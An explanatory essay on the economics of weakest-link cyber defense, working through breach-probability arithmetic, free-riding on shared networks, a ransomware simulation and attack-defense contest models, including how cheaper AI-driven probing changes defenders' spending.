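# Weakest-link defense: why defenders must cover every entry point, what it costs them, and what cheap AI probing changes

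## Why holding every entry point gets harder as their number grows

Weakest-link defense is the problem of protecting something that an attacker can reach in many ways, when one success is enough to do the harm. In computer security, this is usually stated as the attacker needing to succeed once and the defender every time. Lecturers at the University of Twente teach the version from Howard and LeBlanc's programming manual *Writing Secure Code*, which says that the defender must defend all points while the attacker chooses the weakest, and that the defender must stay alert constantly while the attacker strikes at will. Economists say that the defender lives under a weakest-link rule, where everyone's protection equals the lowest level provided at any point, and the attacker under a best-shot rule, where the highest single effort decides the result. *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities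 in a General Lotto Game* (2026) formalizes the claim as a contest that the defender wins only by committing more than the attacker at every point of a network.

The claim holds only if one break-in gives attackers what they want and they can fail many times with little consequence. The defender's entry points must also be separate problems of roughly equal difficulty, so that work on one does little to secure the others.

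Even so, when Libicki, Ablon and Webb (2015) interviewed 18 heads of information security for *The Defender's Dilemma*, most thought that attackers had the upper hand and would keep it. At the time, the market research firm Gartner estimated world spending on computer security at close to $70 billion a year, growing by 10 to 15% annually. The 18 were not a random sample (the researchers found them through personal contacts, and eight came from military services), so the interviews are better evidence of how practitioners felt than of whether attackers had the advantage.

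An *entry point* is any program, device, account or supplier where an attack could succeed. A dental practice might have ten: a computer at reception, a website for booking appointments, six staff email accounts, a printer on the office network, and an outside billing firm that can log in. Together they form the practice's *attack surface*. NIST, the US national standards agency, defines an attack surface as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data.

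Suppose the booking website has a mistake that lets a visitor see another patient's records by changing a number in the web address. The mistake is a *flaw*, also called a vulnerability. Flaws can also come from how someone set up the software. A short script that runs through all the numbers and copies the records is an *exploit*, a working method of using a flaw to break in. Once the maker of the booking software learns of the mistake, it can issue a *patch*, a software change that removes the flaw, but the patch protects only the practices that install it. *Probing* is searching a target for flaws, by hand or by machine, and both the attacker and the software maker can do it.

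### The chance that at least one point fails

Let each entry point have a probability p of failing in a given year, and let a failure at one point have no bearing on any other. A single point holds with probability 1 − p. Independent chances multiply, so all n points hold with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of a breach somewhere is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1%, the chance that all ten of the dental practice's points hold is 0.99 to the tenth power, or 0.904, which leaves about a 10% chance of a breach. Then the owner buys nine more practices and puts every patient's records into one database that can be reached from any of the 100 points. No single point has become weaker, but the chance that all of them hold falls to 0.99 to the hundredth power, or 0.366, and the chance of a breach rises to 63%.

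The formula can also be solved for p, the yearly chance of failure at each point. An owner who will tolerate a 5% chance of a breach per year needs p = 1 − 0.95^(1/n). With ten points, that is 0.51%, or one failure in about 195 years at each point. With 100 points, each can fail only about a tenth as often, at 0.051% per year, or once in about 1,950 years.

*Core Collapse* (2026), a paper from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, applies the same formula to routes through a company's network and adds protective layers. If an attacker gets past any one layer one time in ten, a route with three layers lets the attacker through one time in a thousand. With a hundred such routes, the chance that at least one lets the attacker through rises to 9.5%. A fourth layer on every route would cut that to about 1%, but the defender would have to build it a hundred times. The Alliance offers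 its numbers as illustrations, not measurements.

### What it costs to keep the risk at 5%

The bill depends on how fast money lowers p. *Behavioral and Game-Theoretic Security Investments in Interdependent Systems Modeled by Attack Graphs* (2020) uses a form common in the economics of security, in which a point's chance of failing falls exponentially with the money spent there:

p = p₀ × e^(−x)

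Here p₀ is the chance of failure if nobody spends anything, x is the spending at that point, and e is about 2.718. Each unit of spending divides the chance of failure by about 2.7. More spending therefore always lowers the chance but never brings it to zero, and each unit removes less risk than the one before.

In the harshest case, p₀ = 1, a neglected point is sure to fail, and the spending needed to reach a given p is −ln p, where ln is the natural logarithm. To keep the overall risk at 5% with ten points, each must get down to 0.51%, which takes 5.28 units per point and about 53 in total. With 100 points, each must get down to 0.051%, which takes 7.58 units per point and 758 in total, about 14 times as much. Having ten times as many points accounts for a factor of ten. The rest comes from the extra 2.3 units (the natural logarithm of ten) that every point now needs, including the ten that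 the owner had already protected.

| Entry points | Breach chance if each fails with 1% probability | Failure chance per point that keeps the total at 5% | Spending per point (units) | Total spending (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 3.0 | 3 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.51% | 5.3 | 53 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.051% | 7.6 | 758 |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 0.0051% | 9.9 | 9,878 |

The factor of 14 depends on how often a neglected point fails. If it fails only one year in ten, the costs drop to about 30 and 527 units, and the ratio rises to almost 18.

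The chance of a breach rises even when the budget grows in proportion to the number of points. If the owner of the 100 points has ten times the original 53 units, each point is as safe as before, but the chance that at least one of them is breached rises from 5% to 40%. The Cloud Security Alliance thinks that most organizations do not manage even this much, because they add systems faster than they add security staff and tools, leaving less defense for each system.

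A defender doesn't have to hold the risk at 5%, though. Libicki and his coauthors aim instead for the lowest sum of security spending and expected losses. The same principle applies under the Gordon-Loeb model, which *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) explains for managers: a defender should keep spending until the next dollar of protection saves only a dollar of expected loss. For a single body of data, and under fairly broad conditions, the best amount to spend under the model is no more than about 37% of the loss expected without that spending.

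If a breach would cost the owner of the dental practice 205 units, the cheapest policy with ten entry points is to accept a 5% risk. That means spending 53 units and losing another 10 on average, compared with 205 for doing nothing. With 100 points and the same potential loss, the cheapest policy is to spend nothing. Spending 300 units, 3 on each point, still leaves the chance of a breach above 99%, and making the system safe would cost more than the loss it would prevent. Protection becomes worthwhile only when a breach would cost more than about 755 units. The 37% ceiling does not apply to a system like this, because it assumes that the first money spent does the most good. More entry points can therefore sharply increase the best amount to spend or reduce it to zero, depending on how much the defender stands to lose.

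### The assumptions behind the numbers

Independence is the easiest assumption to doubt. If all ten practices run the same software with the same settings, a flaw in one booking site is a flaw in all ten. In the extreme case, where the practices are exact copies and all fail together, the chain has ten distinct ways to fail instead of 100, and at 1% each its breach chance is back to 10%. A single exploit then opens all ten sites, though a single patch also repairs them if every practice installs it. The Cloud Security Alliance acknowledges that real routes share passwords and equipment, and points out that a stolen password therefore opens several routes, while one well-placed control closes several.

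Critics have disputed for years the idea that one success is enough. *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (2009), on the security blog TaoSecurity, described the opposite problem, in which an intruder leaves many signs and the defender needs to notice only one of them to start a response. By the same formula, if an intruder leaves ten traces and the defender has an independent 10% chance of noticing each, the defender detects the intrusion 65% of the time. Gaynor, in *The worst truism in information security*, objected that the saying makes security teams undervalue work that removes no flaws. For instance, isolating programs from one another can force an attacker to find and combine several flaws, and scrambling stored passwords makes them less useful to a thief. Many serious attacks need a further stage after the first break-in, such as moving from an employee's computer to the attacker's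 actual target. The protection this gives depends on what the defender has put between the two, and on some networks it is very little.

The table also assumes that every point is equally likely to fail. The Alliance's paper compares two routes to a company's customer data. The direct route leads through a patched database, a divided network and encryption, and with the paper's figures the attacker's chance of success is far below one in a million. The other begins with a deceptive email to a developer who keeps passwords in a browser, and succeeds about once in 2,200 attempts, so it carries nearly all the risk. One weak point can also account for most of the risk in a larger system. If 99 points each fail with a probability of 0.01% and one fails with a probability of 5%, the total risk is 5.9%. Bringing the weak point up to the standard of the others cuts the total to 1%. A defender who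 knows where the weak point is can therefore do far better than the table suggests, but one who has forgotten that it exists will do worse.

Finally, the attacker can keep trying. If each try succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, then k tries at each of n points give a breach chance of 1 − (1 − q)^(nk). The exponent is the product of points and tries, so ten times the tries has the same effect as ten times the points. If 100 points have a combined breach risk of 5% with one try at each, the risk rises to 40% with ten tries at each. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) bases its case on the low cost of repeated attempts. An attacker out for profit can tolerate failing most of the time, and AI agents can probe thousands of targets at almost no additional cost.

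An older example shows how little searching an attacker may need. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson imagined a large program with a million bugs, each taking a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker with a day job tests for 1,000 hours a year and finds one bug. The defender tests for ten million hours a year and finds far more, but Anderson puts the chance that these include the attacker's bug at only 10%. (The stated hours give 1%, which strengthens the point.) Anderson also suggested that a single change to the tools that build the program might remove half of the dangerous bugs at once, or that engineers might make the critical part small enough to search completely.

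Both escapes matter for the formula with nk tries, because repeated tries at one point are seldom independent. If the booking site has no usable flaw left, the thousandth try fails like the first. Attackers also weigh their costs, as Libicki and colleagues stress, and may drop a target that has become too much work, although a state intelligence service set on one victim probably won't.

Defense spending must rise faster than the number of entry points if that number grows, defenders insist on a fixed level of risk, and the four assumptions hold. But defenders may accept more risk, close some entry points, find repairs that cover many at once, or give up, so the arithmetic alone doesn't show whether spending must keep rising.

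The other open question is whether cheap AI probing makes the imbalance worse. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (2025) argues that in many cases it does, because AI agents can explore many lines of attack in parallel and faster than human defenders respond. Some evidence points the other way. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) found that in live contests where AI agents broke into machines and defended them, the gap between attack and defense was no longer statistically significant once a defense counted only if the defended service stayed up. The paper does not extend that result to companies that maintain old systems. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, describe a competition in which one AI system found 77% of the flaws planted by the organizers in real software. They leave open which side gains more from this skill, since a defender can use it to find and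 patch a flaw before an attacker finds it.

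## An island's dike and a shared network: when many people guard one wall

The owner of the dental practices controlled every entry point and paid to defend them all. On many networks, the entry points belong to different people. Each decides how much to spend, but a break-in through one person's entry point harms the others too. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described this problem in 1983 with the example of Anarchia, a low-lying island where each resident builds the stretch of dike along their own shore. Once the sea gets over the lowest stretch, it floods the whole island.

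*Flooding and the weak link game* (2012), a post on an economics blog, describes the choice each of four residents faces. If the other three build high, the fourth should too, because a low stretch would save some work but flood everyone, including its builder. If one of the others builds low, building high is wasted effort. The good outcome, in which everyone builds high, and the bad one, in which everyone builds low, are therefore both Nash equilibria, meaning that no resident can do better by changing only their own choice. Hirshleifer expected residents to reach the good one. According to the post, many experiments, none of which it names, have shown that people usually end up at a worse one.

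Residents who all want a dike may still fail to build it simply because they doubt one another. Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* gives a two-person example from a textbook, in which each resident who builds pays 1 and each gets a benefit of 2 only if both build. Building is then worthwhile for a resident who thinks the other is more than 50% likely to build. With more residents and the same costs and benefits, the chance that all the others build must exceed 50%. If they decide independently, a resident of a four-person island has to think each neighbor is at least 79% likely to build. That figure rises to 93% with ten residents and 99.3% with 100.

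Residents may also want different heights. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), a correction to the original article, shows that nobody builds higher than the resident who wants the least protection, since extra height elsewhere keeps out no water. A higher dike would be best for the island as a whole, but that resident would be worse off building to that height.

Brooks objects that nothing stops a nervous resident from walling off their own plot. If two people split a square island down the middle, each has two side-lengths of shore, and enclosing one plot takes three lengths of wall. The neighbor can share the inner wall and build only two more, for a total of five, compared with four for a joint dike. For a quarter more building, neither has to depend on the other's stretch of shore. On a network, the inner wall would be a barrier between one company's machines and its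 partners' machines. Where such a barrier is cheap and works well, everyone's security no longer depends on the weakest defense.

### Minimum, maximum and sum

The island follows the weakest-link rule, one of three standard ways to combine separate efforts into a common result. Suppose three people work 2, 3 and 7 hours. Under the weakest-link rule the result is the minimum, 2. Under the best-shot rule it is the maximum, 7, and under the total-effort rule it is the sum, 12. One more hour from any of them raises the sum to 13, but the minimum rises to 3 only if the person who worked least adds the hour, and the maximum rises to 8 only if the person who worked most does.

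In *Secure or Insure?*, Grossklags, Christin and Chuang give an example of each from computing. Passwords are a weakest-link problem because one weak password can let an attacker into a whole company. A document that a censor wants to remove stays available as long as one computer still offers it, so its availability depends on the best-protected copy. When many computers each send part of a large file, the transfer speed depends on their combined contributions. Defenders therefore do not always face the weakest-link rule. If they keep backup copies, the best-shot rule applies, and an attacker has to succeed against every copy.

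### Who does the work on a shared network

Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the three rules to computer systems whose reliability depends on several people. Each person's expected payoff is

P(F) × v − c × x

where x is that person's effort, c is the cost of each unit of effort, and v is what a working system is worth to them. F is the minimum, maximum or sum of everyone's efforts, and P(F) is the chance that the system works.

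Suppose a bank, a clinic and a café share a building's network. Effort costs each 1 per unit, and a working network is worth 20 to the bank, 10 to the clinic and 2 to the café. As in the dental practices' cost calculations, each unit of effort divides the chance of failure by about 2.7, and with no effort the network is sure to fail. Acting alone, each would add effort until any more would cost more than it brought in. The bank would stop at 3.0 units, the clinic at 2.3 and the café at 0.7.

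| Rule | Who works | Effort | Chance that the network holds | Best chance for the three as a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | The bank | 3.0 | 95% | 97% |
| Best shot | The bank or the clinic | 3.0 or 2.3 | 95% or 90% | 97% |
| Weakest link | All three, equally | At most 0.7 each | At most 50% | 91% |

Under the total-effort rule, the bank does all the work. Once it has put in 3.0 units, another unit would cost either of the others more than it is worth to them, so they free-ride, benefiting without contributing. Varian expects the bank to do all the work under the best-shot rule too, but the clinic may end up doing it instead. If the clinic has already put in 2.3 units, the bank gets a 90% reliable network for free, and would have to pay for 3.0 units of its own to get 95%.

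No one can free-ride under the weakest-link rule, because anyone who contributes less than the others lowers the result for themselves too. Each of the three matches the lowest effort among the others, up to their own limit, so any common level from zero to 0.7 is an equilibrium. The café has the lowest limit because it has the least to gain relative to its costs, and this keeps the bank at 50% reliability or less, even though it would pay for 95%.

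Varian thinks a group would naturally reach the highest of these equilibria. If members choose in turn and can see earlier choices, it is the only outcome, because whoever goes first can choose the café's limit knowing that the rest will match it. This suggests that letting members of a network check one another's protection before choosing their own would be an easy remedy for mistrust, though it would not raise the café's limit.

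New members change the network's reliability only if they differ from the existing ones. Suppose a hotel that values a working network at 50 joins. Under the total-effort rule, the hotel takes over the work from the bank and reliability rises to 98%, but under the weakest-link rule reliability doesn't improve. If a kiosk that values the network at 1.2 joins instead, it free-rides under the total-effort rule, but under the weakest-link rule reliability drops to 17% at best. A varied group is more likely to include members like the hotel and the kiosk as it grows, so Varian concludes that growth makes total-effort systems more reliable and weakest-link systems less reliable.

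That last result differs from what the breach formula gave for the dental practices because Varian gives the whole system a single chance of failure that depends on the lowest effort, as if one flood tested the entire dike. In the breach formula, every added entry point brings its own chance of failing. A network with many owners usually faces both kinds of risk, so Varian's model leaves out some of the danger of adding entry points.

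The group can do better than the café's level if the law intervenes. Varian shows that a negligence rule works under the weakest-link rule. A court sets a standard of care, and anyone who falls short of it pays the others' losses when the system fails. The standard also lets everyone know which of the many equilibria to expect. For the three neighbors, the best standard is about 2.4 units each, which raises the network's reliability to 91% and the group's combined payoff from 13.9 to 21.9. But the café goes from a gain of 0.3 to a loss of almost 0.6 and would be better off leaving the network. The bank gains more than six units and could easily pay the café to comply, but a negligence rule does not require it to.

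### When the attackers are a group too

So far, failure has happened by chance, without an attacker. When Varian adds one, the chance of failure depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's, and the outcome depends on which side has the lower cost relative to what it stands to gain. If the defender does, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to keep it away. If the attacker does, it keeps attacking and the defender makes as much effort as it can. Cheap probing might lower the cost of attacking, which could push a defender suddenly from modest effort to its limit. The change is sudden partly because only the difference between the two efforts affects the chance of failure.

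In *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (2016), Chowdhury and Topolyan studied a group of defenders under the weakest-link rule facing a group of attackers under the best-shot rule. They used a contest success function, a formula that turns both sides' efforts into each side's chance of winning. The defenders win with probability D / (D + A), where D is the lowest effort among the defenders and A is the highest among the attackers. Everyone on the winning side enjoys the prize.

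In every equilibrium, all the defenders make the same positive effort, while only one attacker makes any. A defender who puts in more than the lowest effort among the others wastes the difference, and one who puts in less reduces everyone's chance of a successful defense, including their own. Only the highest effort among the attackers affects the result, so the other attackers do best to make none.

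If winning is worth 100 to every member of both groups, then in the best equilibrium for the defenders, each defender spends 25 and so does the one active attacker. Each side wins half the time, however many defenders there are. The defenders' total spending rises with the number of points, from 75 with three defenders to 250 with ten, while the attackers' total stays at 25.

The defenders can also get stuck at a lower level of spending, even one so close to zero that they have effectively given up. If each spends only 4, the active attacker's best reply is 16, and the defenders win 20% of the time. No defender can fix this alone. If they could agree to change together, they would each spend 25, which the paper identifies as the only equilibrium that survives such agreements.

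When defenders have unequal stakes, the one who values success least again limits how much the others spend. If winning is worth 300, 100 and 20 to three defenders and 100 to the attacker, each defender spends at most 2.8, and the defenders win one time in six. When there are several attackers, the one who does the work need not be the one with the most to gain.

The free-riding result fits attackers who share a goal, such as the intelligence agencies in one of the paper's examples, any one of which can uncover a plot on behalf of all. It fits criminal gangs poorly, because each gang keeps what it steals and gains little from another's success, so it has no reason to leave the work to another gang. Under the best-shot rule, a second attacker also has no chance of finding a flaw that the first one missed. If each attacker's attempt has a separate chance of success, more attackers mean more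 danger to the defenders, and the model doesn't account for this.

### A simulated economy of ransomware

*Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance* (Hastings and Sethumadhavan, 2025) replaced these small groups with a simulation of 5,000 companies, 50 criminal gangs and 200 insurers. The gangs use ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. The researchers wanted to know whether companies do better when they choose their own security spending or when a rule sets a minimum.

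The numbers come from industry data where possible. Each gang targets 100 companies per round, about as many as a real gang successfully attacks in a year, so a round represents roughly a year. The companies' wealth follows the distribution of revenue among the world's 1,000 largest companies, and the gangs start with about a thousandth as much. A ransom and the recovery afterward cost a company with $1 billion about $5 million, or 0.5% of its wealth.

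At the start, the average company stops 28% of attacks. The researchers matched this figure to the 1% of resources that companies spend on security in a typical year, and assumed that each further increase in spending adds less protection. On their curve, spending 2% in one round stops 52% of attacks. Protection also wears off, because two thirds of the money helps only in the current round and the value of the rest shrinks by 40% per round.

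In each round, every company estimates its risk from the share of companies that fell victim in the previous round. It then invests in security, buys insurance or does nothing, whichever gives the lowest expected loss. The gangs pick targets at random and attack if they expect to profit and can afford the attempt. The game ends when one side has no money left or when 50 rounds pass without an attack.

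With no rules, the companies lost everything in all 100 runs. Most did nothing in most rounds, and average protection soon fell from 28% to almost zero. The gangs took about $17 trillion in ransoms and spent about $300 billion. Protection rose again later, after the gangs had already grown rich.

With a minimum of 1% per round, protection stayed above its starting level and fewer attacks succeeded, but the gangs survived on poor and weakly protected victims. After about 700 rounds the companies had run out of money, most of it spent on security. With a minimum of 2%, average protection passed 70% by the tenth round, before the gangs had time to grow rich. The gangs could no longer afford to attack, and the companies kept a sizable part of their wealth. Higher minimums had the same effect but cost more.

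Insurance changed very little. When every company had to buy it, the companies still lost everything, and the insurers ended about 10% richer than they began. When insurers sold policies without a profit margin, more companies bought them, but the result was the same. Insurance spreads the loss from an attack, but in this simulation it didn't give companies a stronger reason to invest in defense or give gangs a reason to stop attacking.

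Hastings and Sethumadhavan also varied the inputs to their simulation one at a time. When each gang made more attacks, the companies' losses rose, but less than proportionally, probably because the gangs began to compete for the same victims. If that holds outside the simulation, ten times as much automated probing would do less than ten times the damage.

### Does the 2% result support a legal minimum?

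Much of the 2% rule's advantage comes from when the simulation stops. Spending 2% of wealth per round uses up half of it in 34 rounds and 64% in 50. Companies without a rule lose half only after about 500 rounds, so at round 50 the companies under the rule are almost certainly much poorer than those left to choose for themselves. They end with more because their simulation stops soon afterward, while the other runs for thousands of rounds until nothing remains. If the 2% stayed compulsory, it would consume 98% of their wealth by round 194, even if no attacks occurred. Dropping the rule once the attacks stopped would hardly help, since protection wears off quickly.

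The underlying problem is that the simulation treats a company's revenue as a stock of wealth that never refills. Hastings and Sethumadhavan also tested a version in which wealth grows. When it grew by 1% or more per round, the companies outgrew their losses to ransomware even though their protection fell to zero. The researchers drew no strong conclusion from this and did not report how a compulsory minimum performs when wealth grows. With 1% growth, a 2% minimum would shrink a company's wealth by about 1% per round, so the rule could easily do more harm than the ransomware gangs.

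The companies that the rule outperforms minimize their expected loss for the coming round only. They don't consider that spending now would leave the gangs poorer later, or that some of the protection they buy will last. The comparison therefore shows that a rule can beat short-sighted calculation, but not that it can beat the best that companies could do.

In an earlier model, in *COMMAND* (Hastings, Piersma and Sethumadhavan, 2022), companies lost nothing to attackers in about 65% of the settings tested, even without a minimum. In the other 35% a minimum helped, and the useful levels were roughly 10% to 40% of a defender's assets. The best level also depended on how well defenders spent the money. These results are another reason why a regulator could not take the 2%, which rests on one set of assumptions, as an estimate for real companies.

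The mechanism is more convincing than the number. Weakly protected companies pay ransoms that finance later attacks on everyone else, and no company considers this when deciding what to spend on security. Hastings and Sethumadhavan say the result is evidence that security is a weakest-link game. But the gangs in their simulation cannot see how well a particular company protects itself, and they decide whether to attack based on an estimate of average protection. Exempting one company out of 5,000 should therefore make almost no difference, whereas on Hirshleifer's island one missing stretch of dike floods everyone. The simulation is closer to a total-effort game, in which a rule could exempt the smallest companies and still achieve most of its effect.

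That matters because small companies would probably find a minimum hardest to meet. The simulation can't measure that burden, since about 95% of its companies have revenue above $500 million. It also assumes that the same percentage of revenue buys the same protection at any size. Under a 2% rule, a dental practice with $1 million in revenue would have $20,000 to spend, less than the salary of one security specialist, while a company with $1 billion would have $20 million. A shop that keeps 3% of its revenue as profit would lose a third of that profit if it raised security spending from 1% to 2% of revenue.

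The simulation also assumes that a break-in at one company never spreads to another, which makes the case for a minimum look weaker than it is. In practice, a password stolen from a supplier can open its customers' systems. When break-ins can spread, each company's neglect raises its neighbors' risk, and companies that decide separately spend too little on security. The economists Kunreuther and Heal made this argument in 2003, and *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) builds on it.

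Companies can also spend too much on security. If an attacker only wants the easiest victim, one company's protection sends the attacker to another, and *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) concludes that each company then overspends to avoid being next. Grossklags and colleagues found the same for almost all settings of a game in which only the least-protected player suffers. A spammer who can use any machine behaves like this attacker, and a minimum security standard for everyone would still leave someone least protected. A minimum helps more against a thief who enters through a small supplier to reach a large customer. There, the customer has the most to gain from the supplier's security, and having the customer pay for it may be cheaper than requiring it by law of every small firm.

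## A contest on many fronts: the model and its test with 96 students

A defender who owns every entry point doesn't have to rely on other defenders, but still faces an opponent who can adapt to the defense. *Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) models this situation as a game between one defender and one attacker. The game has n fronts, which in computer security are entry points. The defender wins a prize worth vD if all n fronts hold, and the attacker wins a prize worth vA if at least one falls. Each side chooses how much to spend on each front without seeing the other's choice, and neither gets the money back.

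For a company, vD is the loss it avoids by preventing a breach. A payoff of zero therefore means that the company ends up no better off than if it had spent nothing and suffered the breach.

The contest success function is the same simple proportion as in Chowdhury and Topolyan's group contest, but it applies at each point separately. If the defender spends xD at a point and the attacker spends xA, the point holds with probability

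xD / (xD + xA)

A point where the defender spends 15 and the attacker 5 holds 75% of the time. *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2010) compares this to a lottery in which each side buys tickets and a random draw picks the winner. The bigger spender usually wins, but luck plays a large part. The draws at different points are independent, so the chance that every point holds is again the product of their individual chances.

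Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, fully solve the game and prove that it has only one equilibrium. The equilibrium's form depends on how vD compares with (n − 1) × vA.

If vD is at least (n − 1) × vA, the defender always defends. Each side spends the same amount at every point:

xD = vA × vD^(n+1) / (vA + vD)^(n+1)

xA = vA² × vD^n / (vA + vD)^(n+1)

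If vD is less than (n − 1) × vA, the attacker still spends the same amount at every point, but the defender does so only with probability q, and otherwise spends nothing anywhere:

xD = vD × (n − 1)^n / n^(n+1), with probability q = vD / ((n − 1) × vA)

xA = vD × (n − 1)^(n−1) / n^(n+1)

Dividing one formula in the first pair by the other shows that the two sides spend in proportion to their prizes, so each point holds with probability vD / (vA + vD). Their combined spending at each point equals vA times the chance that every point holds. Adding points lowers that chance, and so lowers the spending at each point.

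### The budget rises, then falls

If the defender's prize is 200 and the attacker's is 40, each point holds five times in six, as long as the defender always defends. The table, calculated from the published formulas, shows what happens as the number of points grows. Its spending figures are averages that include the times when the defender spends nothing.

| Entry points | Chance that the defender defends at all | Defender's total spending | Attacker's total spending | Chance that every point holds | Defender's payoff |
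|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 27.8 | 5.6 | 83% | 138.9 |
| 4 | 100% | 64.3 | 12.9 | 48% | 32.2 |
| 5 | 100% | 67.0 | 13.4 | 40% | 13.4 |
| 6 | 100% | 67.0 | 13.4 | 33% | 0 |
| 10 | 56% | 38.7 | 7.7 | 19% | 0 |
| 20 | 26% | 18.9 | 3.8 | 9% | 0 |

The defender's budget rises with each added entry point up to five, but by less each time. A sixth leaves the budget unchanged and eliminates the defender's remaining gain. Beyond six, the budget falls because the defender gives up increasingly often.

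To see why, suppose a defender with ten points always defended and both sides spent according to the first pair of formulas. The defender would pay 53.8 for a 16% chance of keeping a prize of 200. That chance is worth 32.3, so the defender would lose 21.5 on average and do better to spend nothing.

The defender in the model covers either all ten points or none. Covering only some would not help, because an attacker who spends a little at every point is sure to win at any the defender leaves open.

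Giving up every time can't be an equilibrium either. If the attacker knew the defender would spend nothing, it would spend almost nothing itself, and the defender could then hold all ten points for very little. In equilibrium, the defender gives up only some of the time. The attacker spends just enough, about 0.8 per point, to leave the defender indifferent between defending and giving up. Defending costs 69.7 and succeeds 35% of the time, and that chance of success is worth exactly 69.7.

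The figure of about 56% for defenders with ten points is more naturally read as the share of similar defenders who defend than as the chance that each one does, because companies don't decide at random whether to have a security department. Those who don't defend might accept the occasional breach, or stop keeping anything valuable where an attacker can reach it.

Clark and Konrad also considered defenders with an advantage at each point, and found that their payoff still falls to zero when there are enough points. If every unit of defense counted double in the example, the payoff would reach zero at 11 points instead of six.

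A defender may also surrender when the two sides choose in turn. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), the defender invests first and the attacker responds. Enough investment can remove the attacker's reason to attack, but if it costs more than the loss it would prevent, the defender does better to invest less.

The owner of the dental practices insisted on a 5% risk, and costs kept rising. In this model, the defender weighs safety against its cost, and the attacker weighs the chance of success against the cost of attacking. In the example, a defender who goes from one point to five spends more than twice as much and is still less than half as likely to hold them all.

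### When attacking gets cheaper

If each unit of attack costs c, the attacker's payoff is vA times the chance of success, minus c times the number of units. Dividing this payoff by c doesn't change the attacker's choices, and gives a game in which each unit costs 1 and the prize is vA / c. Halving the cost of attack therefore has the same effect on both sides' efforts as doubling the attacker's prize, as Kovenock and colleagues note in a footnote.

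The next table applies it to a defender with four entry points and a prize of 200. An attack at the original cost corresponds to vA = 40. These too are calculations from the published formulas.

| Cost of attack | Equivalent attacker's prize | Chance that the defender defends at all | Defender's total spending | Chance that every point holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four times the original | 10 | 100% | 31.3 | 82% |
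| Twice the original | 20 | 100% | 49.7 | 68% |
| Original | 40 | 100% | 64.3 | 48% |
| 80% of the original | 50 | 100% | 65.5 | 41% |
| Half | 80 | 83% | 52.7 | 26% |
| A quarter | 160 | 42% | 26.4 | 13% |
| A tenth | 400 | 17% | 10.5 | 5% |

Cheaper attacks always make the defender less safe, but they increase defense spending only until the attacker's equivalent prize reaches vD / n, which is 50 with four points to defend. Beyond that, spending falls because the chance of holding every point is so small that another unit of defense adds too little protection to be worth its cost. The defender begins to surrender outright slightly later, when the equivalent prize passes vD / (n − 1), or 66.7.

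The attacker also spends less. When effort costs a quarter as much, the attacker puts in 64% more of it but pays 5.3 instead of 12.9, and wins 87% of the time instead of 52%. Low spending on defense can therefore be a sign that the defender is losing, and lower spending by criminals does not show that they are attacking less.

How soon a defender reaches the peak depends on the stakes and the number of points. A bank that has four points to defend and stands to lose 100 times what a thief would gain would keep raising its budget as attacks got cheaper, until they cost a twenty-fifth of what they do now. With 1,000 separate points and the same stakes, it would already be far past the peak. Cheap AI probing could therefore raise one organization's security budget and lower another's, even if both face the same attackers.

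In Clark and Konrad's model, the attacker can't change the cost of attack. In *The Adversarial Discount*, attackers can also pay for AI that makes existing defenses less effective. The attacker gains more from buying this AI when a company has invested more in defense, because there is more protection to erode. A defender who responds to cheap attacks by adding protection may therefore give attackers a reason to improve their tools. The table leaves out this effect.

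### When both sides' costs fall equally

AI can also make defense cheaper. If a unit of effort costs each side half as much as before, both prizes double relative to costs, and in the model both sides double their effort at every point. Twice the effort at half the price costs the same, so the defender with four points still spends 64.3 and still holds all of them 48% of the time. The same is true for any equal proportional fall in costs and any number of points, because only the ratio of the two sides' costs matters.

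A fall in the defender's costs alone therefore works like an equal rise in the attacker's. With four points, halving the defender's costs cuts the budget from 64.3 to 49.7 and raises the chance of holding every point to 68%. But better defensive tools can also increase spending by making defense worth attempting. With ten points, halving the defender's costs raises the budget from 38.7 to 70.1, because a defender who used to give up 44% of the time now always defends. The chance of holding every point rises from 19% to 39%.

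A defender can get such a saving by buying protection that covers every point at once, which Kovenock and Roberson call an infrastructure investment in their 2010 survey. Their military example is a command center that serves all battlefields for the price of serving one. A software equivalent is Anderson's idea of fixing the tools that build a program instead of fixing its bugs one by one. If such a measure protected ten points for half the price of protecting them separately, the defender would get the whole improvement from 19% to 39%.

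The result for equal cost reductions is partly built into the model, though, because the model uses a proportional rule. As *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) explains, multiplying both sides' resources by the same number under such a rule leaves the odds unchanged, so spending 6 against 4 gives the same odds as 60 against 40. In Varian's model with an attacker, where the difference between the two efforts decides the outcome, 60 against 40 would be far more lopsided than 6 against 4.

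In other models of computer security, equal gains for attacker and defender also need not cancel out. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes 2019 work by Garfinkel and Dafoe, who found that when both sides invest more, the extra investment tends to help the attacker if both invest little and the defender if both invest a lot. An attacker can use any flaw that the defender has missed, so a little searching by both sides leaves plenty to exploit. With enough searching, the defender may have found nearly everything the attacker could find. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* adds that companies that do not invest in defense will not get this benefit. Equal speed-ups also need not cancel out in a race to patch a known flaw before someone exploits it, because the outcome depends on how many days the flaw stays open.

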